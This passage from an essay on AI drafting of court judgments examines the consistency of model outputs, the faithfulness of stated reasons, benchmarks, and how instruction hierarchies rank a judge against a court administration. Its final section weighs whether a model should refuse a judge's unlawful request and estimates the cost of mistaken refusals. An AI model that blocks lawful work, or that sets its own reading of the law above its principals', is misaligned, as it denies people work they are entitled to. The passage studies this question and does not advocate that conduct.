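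The problem has probably shrunk since then but not disappeared. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a small check in which three newer models each marked 15 Thai bar exam answers three times, again with randomness set to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 gave practically the same marks each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied, usually by a fraction of a mark. Marking an essay is different from deciding an appeal, but the check shows that setting randomness to zero doesn't guarantee identical results.

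Rewording a request is a separate test from repeating it. Suppose a judge asks "Should the court extend time for this tenant?" and the model says yes in all 20 runs. She then asks "Should the court hold this tenant to the deadline?" and it again says yes every time. The two answers contradict each other, so they are useless to her even though each is repeatable. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) confirms that a model can become more consistent when a request is repeated and less consistent when it is reworded, or the other way round.

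The "judges" in that paper are models that grade other models' output, and so are the 25 in *JudgeSense* (2026). Rewording reduced their consistency on all four of the benchmark's tasks. *JudgeSense* recommends comparing this effect with how often a model disagrees with itself on identical requests, which is sensible for courts too. For example, a model's answer in the late appeal might change in 12% of reworded requests. If it also changes in 11% of identical requests, the wording has little effect, but if it never changes when the request is identical, the wording explains all of the changes.

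### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Most of these tests measure what a model decides, but a judge who reads a draft mostly looks at its reasons, and may assume that they explain the decision. A model's training rewards text that resembles good legal reasoning or that people prefer, whether or not the text describes how the model reached its answer. If the model states the outcome before the reasons, those reasons can't have produced it. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the outcome, because each new word depends on the earlier ones. Anything else in the request can also influence the outcome, including things the draft never mentions.

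Some systems separate the decision from the written reasoning by design. *JUSTICE* (Wu, Zhang and Li, 2026) divides the drafting of Chinese criminal judgments between two language models. Other software first finds relevant statutes and one similar past case. The first model uses these to decide the charge, the articles of law, the prison term and the fine. The second receives that conclusion with the facts, the full text of the past case and a template, and writes the judgment. A reader sees reasoning that appears to lead to, say, 18 months in prison, but the first model set that term before the second wrote the reasoning.

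The researchers see this as an improvement, because judges also form a preliminary view before they write. The system got more charges and prison terms right than the alternatives they tested. They scored the written reasons by how closely they resembled those in the original judgment, and with a small Qwen model the reasons scored 0.86 out of 1 for similarity in meaning. This score can't show why the first model chose 18 months, because the second model had no access to the first model's decision process.

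Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The expert found none of the analyses unsound, only different in how they weighed the arguments. In one case, about limits on commercial speech, the models had to decide whether a restriction went further than necessary. They found that it did when they struck it down and that it didn't when they upheld it. The reasons fit the result each time, but they don't explain why the same model reached different results on different runs.

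This evidence is indirect. The models wrote their analysis before naming the winner, so the analysis may have determined their choice. A more direct test would add a possible influence to the case file. A court could prepare two copies of the late-appeal file, identical except that one contains a clerk's note calling the tenant a nuisance, and run the model on each copy 20 times. If refusals rise from 4 to 15 and every draft gives the length of the delay as the reason, the stated reasons are at best incomplete. Repeated runs are needed because a single changed answer could be due to chance.

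The court could also test whether the reason given in a draft affected the outcome. If the draft refuses the extension because the delay harmed the landlord, the court can rerun the model with an added letter in which the landlord says the delay made no difference to him. If the model still refuses and now cites the general importance of deadlines, the harm probably wasn't the reason for the refusal.

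Human judges might not do better. In the war crimes experiment in section 4, the judges' reasons didn't mention the defendants' personal characteristics, although these affected their decisions. Reasons are still useful when they aren't a true account of how somebody decided, because an appeal court can check whether they justify the result. But they are weak evidence that nothing improper influenced the decision. So a supplier can't rebut a charge of bias just by pointing to the neutral reasons its model gives.

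### The polarity score in JusticeAxis

JusticeAxis, the benchmark of 256 criminal cases from 18 countries introduced in section 7, is meant to measure how a model goes wrong as well as how often. On the 128 cases used for the main results, each model had to work out the charge from the evidence, then give an outcome, a sentence and reasons.

Tu and colleagues match each answer to the closest of three judgments: the court's own, a rigid one, and an ungrounded one that lacks a proper legal basis. The distance between two judgments grows if the type of outcome differs, for instance prison instead of a fine, and with the gap between the sentences. They compare sentences on a logarithmic scale, so the step from two years to four counts for roughly as much as the step from ten to twenty. An answer that lands closest to either of the two flawed judgments is a miss. The polarity score then shows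 which way the misses lean:

polarity = (rigid misses − ungrounded misses) / all misses

The score runs from 1, if every miss is rigid, to −1, if every miss is ungrounded. GPT-5.6 missed 8 of the 128 cases, 7 towards the rigid judgment and 1 towards the ungrounded one, so its score is (7 − 1) / 8 = 0.75. Qwen3.8-27B missed 58, of which 19 were rigid and 39 ungrounded, so its score is (19 − 39) / 58 = −0.34.

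GPT-5.6's score of 0.75 is based on only eight misses, so the model may be less rigid than the score suggests. If one of its seven rigid misses had been ungrounded instead, the score would have been (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5. The reported margin of error is about 0.45 either way. Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 7 rigid misses and 5 ungrounded ones, scores 0.17 with an even wider margin, so it may not lean in either direction.

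The polarity score also doesn't show how often a model misses. When the researchers added a published method for legal search to Qwen3.8-27B, it scored 0.84, slightly more than GPT-5.6, but that score was based on 25 misses. A buyer who saw only the polarity scores would think the two systems were much alike. Without the search method, Qwen3.8-27B had scored −0.34. JusticeAgent, the researchers' own system, moved the model's score to 0.26 and raised its matches with the court from 70 cases to 109. How a court sets up a model may therefore affect its lean as much as which model it buys.

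It is less clear that the benchmark measures a balance between rules and circumstances. Ranking the 14 systems by how often they matched the court gave almost the same order as ranking them by how often they named the right charge, with a correlation of 0.98. A system that calls a killing murder when the court convicted the defendant of manslaughter will probably propose a longer sentence. The longer sentence may put its answer closest to the rigid judgment, even though the system misread the evidence rather than applying a rule too strictly.

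As noted in section 7, JusticeAxis also treats the recorded outcome as correct, and these public cases may have been in the models' training data. A model could recognise an unusual crime even with the names changed. A court could avoid the training problem by testing a model on decisions the court made after the model's training ended. The court would also have to grade the model's reasons itself, because the benchmark compares only outcomes. A draft that gave the recorded sentence but cited an invented precedent would count as a match.

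### Hard cases without an agreed answer

A tester can count right answers on easy questions, but as Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, hard ones have no agreed answer. Treating the majority's decision as the right answer doesn't help much. GPT-4o sided with the majority in 53.9% of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's cases, but in the rest it often sided with an experienced judge who had written a careful dissent. Comparing a model with the average judge, as in section 8, has the same weakness.

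An alternative is to grade the arguments rather than the outcome. For *CourtReasoner*, a 2025 benchmark based on American court opinions, legal experts assessed how well AI agents could argue both sides of a dispute. More than 60% of the outputs from leading models contained invalid arguments. The expert who reviewed Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's answers found nothing unsound, but those models had been given both sides' best arguments and only had to weigh them. Finding valid arguments appears to be harder than weighing them. Graders will disagree, as the two law graduates did in section 6, so a court should have several of them work separately and publish how far they differed.

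A court can also test whether a model's answers to related cases are consistent. If a hospital stay excuses a tenant's delay, the same stay should excuse a shorter delay, unless something else has changed. The court could give the model a series of case files that differ only in the length of the delay, from one day to a year. If the model grants an extension at 5 days, refuses at 10 and grants one again at 20, at least one of those answers is wrong, wherever the cutoff should be. This test requires agreement only on which side a fact favors, which is much easier to get than agreement on the result.

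Finally, a court could check whether the draft presents the question as open, as Hart's account in section 3 would require. A follower of Dworkin would want the model to look for the right answer instead, but followers of either could agree that the judge needs to see the strongest argument on the other side.

Tests like these can seem neutral, but most of them assume an alignment target.

| Test | What counts as passing | Target it assumes |
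|---|---|---|
| Looking up authorities | Each source exists and supports the claim | Hardly any, since a false citation helps nobody |
| Checking that the law is binding and current | The draft follows statute and precedent | The enacted law |
| Comparing outcomes with past judgments | The model decides as the courts did | Past judges |
| Asking judges to rate drafts | Judges find the drafts useful | The judge |
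| Changing the advocate, as in section 6 | Skilled advocacy alone doesn't win cases | The parties' right to a fair procedure |
| Changing a fact | Only the facts on the tester's list change the answer | Whichever target supplied the list |

It is harder to say whether rewording a request should change the model's draft. If two judges describe the same late appeal differently and get opposite drafts, the parties can fairly complain of unequal treatment. But if one judge has also said which way she wants to decide, a model built to serve her is supposed to change its draft, and a tester who expects the same outcome both times will record that as a failure.

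Whether a model passes a test of how it handles facts also depends on where the tester's list of relevant facts comes from. In the original version of the late appeal, the statute gives no power to extend time. If the tester deletes the hospital stay from the file and the model drafts the same dismissal as before, it passes under a list drawn from the statute. It fails under a list drawn from someone's idea of justice, because it treated a tenant who was in hospital exactly like one who forgot. The supplier might report either result in its brochure as a score for accuracy.

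## Ranking the targets when they conflict

A court that buys a drafting model can keep more than one target by ranking them, having a second model check the judge, or changing what the judge sees and when. The hardest test for each design is a judge who wants something the statute forbids.

### Law first, then the judge

The most natural ranking puts enacted law and binding precedent first. They determine which outcomes are open. The judge chooses among those outcomes, and the model writes a draft that reaches the one she picks. The draft has to answer the losing party's arguments. If the result looks unfair, the model tells the judge in a separate note but doesn't change the draft. This ranking combines the arguments for the separate targets and is not any one author's proposal.

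In the late appeal, this ranking leads to much the same drafts as the instructions suggested in section 7. In the original case, the model drafts a dismissal with a note, which would also mention that the 14 days might run from the day the tribunal's letter arrived. In the variant, where the court may extend time, the model waits for the judge to decide and then drafts that decision.

The top of the ranking requires someone to decide which outcomes the law allows before the judge can choose among them, and in this design the model decides. If it reads "shall be dismissed" literally, the argument about the letter ends up in a note, although it may be the most important legal question in the case. A court could tell the model to treat only undisputed points as limits and pass every contested reading to the judge. That would protect her choice, but the model would have to recognise what lawyers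 dispute. The ranking would also settle little in hard cases, though it would still stop a draft that overlooked a clear deadline.

### How developers rank instructions

A court would probably build its ranking on top of a commercial model whose developer already has a ranking of its own. OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists the new version's values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

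In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new Model Spec with the old and reports that the order of authority has hardly changed. The table lists the levels from the 2025 version alongside their likely counterparts in a court.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Counterpart in a court |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules | OpenAI |
| System | OpenAI's rules for particular products or users | OpenAI |
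| Developer | The customer who builds an application | The court administration or its software firm |
| User | The person typing | The judge or her clerk |
| Guideline | OpenAI's weakest defaults, which context can override | OpenAI |
| No authority | Quoted text, uploaded material and search results | The appeal form, the landlord's reply and often the statute |

Litigants' documents rank last. In the 2025 version, OpenAI gives instructions in them no authority unless someone higher in the ranking grants it. That stops hidden commands, but the documents also contain arguments, which the judge has a duty to answer. A ranking of instructions doesn't include that duty unless the court adds it.

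The statute may also reach the model as a search result, in which case it matters only because the judge has asked for a legal decision. If she then tells the model to ignore the deadline, the order of authority gives it no obvious reason to object. The root rules cover breaking the law, and Mowshowitz reports that the new version puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws", but OpenAI probably did not have judges' legal errors in mind. A judge who misapplies a deadline normally makes an error for an appeal court to correct and does not commit an offence.

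Care comes closest to covering litigants. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. In a court, that could mean considering the tenant's hospital stay and respecting the duty to hear both sides. But the new guidance on social norms is a default, and OpenAI has lowered its rule on controlling side effects to a level where users can explicitly override it, so the tenant's protection may depend on the judge choosing not to override it.

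Another default helps prevent sycophancy. Newsroom America reports that users may ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer one from what they seem to want to hear. The model should give a judge the strongest case for an extension if asked, but answer objectively if the judge only sounds sympathetic to the tenant.

The court administration could fill many of the gaps with a few developer-level instructions, such as "Treat statutes in force as binding" and "Answer every argument the losing party made". The most worrying feature of this arrangement is that the judge couldn't override them, because developers outrank users. Judicial independence normally means that an administrator may not tell a judge how to decide a case, but here the administrator's instructions would prevail over the judge's in every draft. Although an instruction to follow the law seems harmless, one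 to "interpret time limits strictly" would not be, and the judge might never see it. Judges should preferably write these instructions, or at least be able to read them.

Anthropic names three kinds of principal for Claude: the company itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. A court administration would usually be an operator and a judge a user, while a litigant would be neither. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. According to Lawfare, the constitution's high-level values override any other instruction from Anthropic or a user. This override could help a tenant facing a cruel order, but a court will find it harder to predict how Claude will apply such general values in an ordinary eviction.

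The law professor Yuval Shany criticises this ranking in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. He points out that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of users and operators, and that it is unclear how the company's more specific guidelines rank against each other. Both points would matter to a court, especially if Anthropic were a party to the case. A court should also ask whether the constitution covers the model it is buying, because Askell and colleagues wrote the document for Anthropic's general-access models and acknowledge that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

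Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. A court that relied on a published ranking would still have to test whether the model follows it.

### Caputo's checking model

Caputo, who researches legal alignment at the University of Oxford, proposes a model that checks the judge's reasoning. A court could combine it with another model that writes the drafts. He bases the proposal on a wider claim that alignment and jurisprudence (the study of how judges should decide) have the same structure. A judge extends patterns from precedent to a new case, much as a model extends patterns from its training data. When several extensions fit equally well, both need values to choose between them. In both fields, people also try to control a powerful decision-maker with words they wrote before anyone knew what the cases would be.

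The comparison works well for that last problem. A developer who tells a model to be fair and a legislature that writes "in the interests of justice" have both left the difficult part for later. It works less well for precedent. A judge follows an earlier decision because a court with authority made it, and she can explain why it doesn't apply to new facts. Training data can also include newspaper columns and losing arguments, which influence a model although nobody gave them any authority. The analogy supports borrowing legal methods to train models, but it doesn't justify treating a model's output as a ruling.

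Researchers have begun to borrow such methods under the name "legal alignment". Caputo mentions work that uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and reasoning from past cases. Law is an attractive target for AI systems in general because legislatures and courts make it in public, while a company writes its own guidelines. Choosing law as the target settles less in a courtroom, where the tenant and the landlord already agree that the law governs but disagree about what it requires.

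For the checking model, the public would first agree on principles for analysing the law, without knowing which side those principles would favour in particular cases. The model would learn from the precedents the judge relied on and from related areas of law, then assess whether her decision and reasons plausibly extend those precedents. Caputo hopes this would make it harder for judges to choose the result they like and justify it afterwards. He also suggests a simpler version, in which a classifier learns from past cases which facts led to liability and then indicates whether a new ruling fits the trend.

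Caputo's ideas for training models in general suggest a way to get the public to agree on principles. People would choose a principle such as fairness, a model would generate borderline examples, and the people would say whether each one shows that principle. When people who started from different principles agree about an example, it becomes a fixed point for later cases, much as Sunstein describes people agreeing on results without agreeing on theory. A tribunal could ask tenants and landlords about a hospital stay, a wrong date given by a clerk and a forgotten letter, and might find that they agree on two of the three.

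In the variant of the late appeal, this checker would be most useful if the judge refused the extension although earlier courts had granted one to similar patients. She could still refuse, but she would know that she had to explain the difference. In the original case, the checker would warn her if it found no precedent that allows the appeal. It would do so even if she had written the decision herself, whereas a ranking inside a drafting model has no effect on a judge who doesn't use the model.

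A checker that compares a decision with past decisions can't easily distinguish an error from an improvement. Caputo accepts that such a checker would have to account for changes in the law. His example is American free speech law, where the Supreme Court replaced its "clear and present danger" test with an "imminent lawless action" test. A model trained on the older cases might well have marked the decision that made this change as a departure from precedent.

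Caputo also expects models to be more objective than judges because they aren't motivated by political outcomes. But a model can be biased without a motive, as the survey of reasonable amounts in section 7 suggests. If the drafting model and the checker share a bias, the checker will approve the draft, and the judge may mistake that approval for an independent second opinion.

Who receives the checker's report also matters. If the judge gets it before she signs, it works like a comment from a colleague. If it goes to the people who decide on her promotion, she has a reason to write whatever will earn a good report. Caputo calls having the model decide cases itself the "obvious final stage", but adds that there may be representational or humanistic reasons to keep human judges.

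### Paired drafts and better interfaces

A court can also change how the judge uses the model without changing the model itself. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, object to the chat window because it shows one answer from one model and hides how much the answers vary. They warn that even a random answer can influence a judge and cite a laboratory experiment on sentencing in which an arbitrary figure had at least as much effect as precedent.

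Researchers have proposed "AI-resilient" interfaces, which help people notice a model's mistakes and recover from them. One version shows several answers side by side and highlights where they overlap. It also archives the outputs so others can examine them later. For long documents, it can highlight the important passages and keep the rest of the text on the page. A judge in a hurry might still skip a sentence about a tenant's hospital stay, but the model would not have deleted it.

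Nielsen and colleagues use Judge Newsom's two opinions from section 4 as case studies. They found his results in the trampoline case brittle and poorly documented, and think a better interface would probably have revealed this sooner. They argue that the right tools would also have made collecting his 30 answers in *Deleon* faster and more transparent.

For the variant of the late appeal, such an interface might show that 12 of 20 drafts grant the extension and 8 refuse it. The judge would see that the answer is unstable and could read the best draft on each side. Nielsen and colleagues worry that judges will turn to models mainly in hard cases, where models may be more likely to fail. An unsure judge is also most likely to treat the 12 drafts as a majority vote.

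The paired drafts suggested in section 5, one for each outcome, are a simpler version of the same idea. The court can also have the judge form her own view before consulting the model, as Quebec's guidelines and the researchers who studied Shanghai's "206" system recommend. She might type "extend, one day, landlord unharmed", and the system would store this before it showed her anything. If she later refused the extension, she could look back at her first view and ask herself whether a fact or a well-written paragraph had changed her mind.

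Paired drafts suit the variant better than the original case. If the statute requires dismissal, a polished draft that allows the appeal suggests a choice the judge doesn't have. The system would first need to establish whether she has any discretion, so the court still has to decide who determines what the law allows.

We have much less evidence about how judges respond to these features than about how models behave. Nielsen and colleagues argue from two opinions by one judge and research on how people use computers, and call for more testing. The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan varied access and training, not how the tool displayed its answers. Liu and Li's experiment comes closer to testing the effect of deciding first, but its evidence was mixed. If reasons generated afterwards reinforce a judge's initial view, recording that view could make her more stubborn as well as more independent.

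A court could test this fairly cheaply with closed files. It could randomly assign judges to read one draft or two, ask half of each group to record a view before reading, and plant the same error in the drafts. It could then compare how many judges in each group notice the error to see whether the extra reading is worth the time.

Any design also has to leave room for judges who are better than the tool. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study in which about 10% of judges outperformed an instrument for predicting reoffending. They want such judges to know that they do better and to use their own judgment, but judges can't easily know this unless someone measures their individual performance.

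### A draft the statute forbids

Suppose the judge in the original late appeal reads the strict draft and the note, finds no lawful way to save the appeal, and types "Allow it anyway." The model can comply, comply and attach a note, or decline.

The argument for complying is that the decision is hers, and the landlord can appeal. She may know something the model doesn't, such as a ruling from last week that struck down the deadline, or she may just want to see how weak the argument looks on paper. A refusal wouldn't stop her, since she can write the decision herself. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Model Spec partly supports this. It warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and says the model should raise overlooked consequences without treating its own prediction as the user's decision. But the passage's example is someone about to send an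 angry email, whereas the judge's decision affects another person's flat. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also state that the company's rules don't replace legal requirements or professional duties, so she couldn't defend the decision by saying the model was allowed to write it.

The model could comply in two ways. The draft could admit that the statute requires dismissal and say that the court is departing from it because the tenant was in hospital. The landlord would then know exactly what to attack on appeal, and would probably win. Or the draft could invent an exception, or cite a decision that doesn't support one. A model can write the first kind of draft, but it shouldn't write the second for anyone, because it deceives the parties and the appeal court about the law.

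A note takes little effort and resembles what a good clerk would do. The model quotes the words "shall be dismissed", writes that it found no power to extend time, lists any lawful alternatives and writes the open version of the draft. But this judge already knows all of it, and nobody else may ever see the note. The court could keep the notes and let the parties read them on appeal. That would give the landlord his best argument, but judges might stop asking the model about anything doubtful. Notes must also be rare, or judges will stop reading them.

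The case for declining is stronger than it may seem. A court shouldn't pay for a tool that helps it exceed its powers. A refusal also makes the judge write the reasons herself, which restores the check described in section 5. The court administration could bring about a refusal by adding a one-line instruction, at the developer level, to treat statutes as binding. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's order of priority for instructions, that line would override the judge's request, and the model should typically ignore the overridden request.

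The main objection to declining is that the model will sometimes be wrong about the law. Suppose judges request 1,000 drafts, ten of which would be unlawful. A model that catches all ten and mistakenly objects to 2% of the other 990 will object about 30 times, and about 20 of those objections will be mistakes. Each mistake wastes a minute of a judge's time if the model only adds a note, but if it refuses, it blocks a lawful draft and puts its reading of the law above that of the judge whose job is to interpret it.

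A note therefore seems the better response to an ordinary legal error, with refusal kept for invented law, invented facts and clear abuses such as jailing a personal enemy. But how much a note protects the parties depends on which mistake the judge makes. If she wrongly allows the late appeal, the landlord waits longer for his flat, whereas if she wrongly dismisses the appeal of a tenant who filed on day 13, bailiffs may have emptied the flat before a higher court reads the file.

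Before it drafts anything for requests like these, the model could ask the judge which legal ground she is relying on. If she answers that the deadline has been struck down, the model can look up the ruling and write the draft. If she gives a weak ground, the model can write it into the decision under her name, where the losing party can challenge it. If she has no ground, the model has no reasons to write up and should tell her so.
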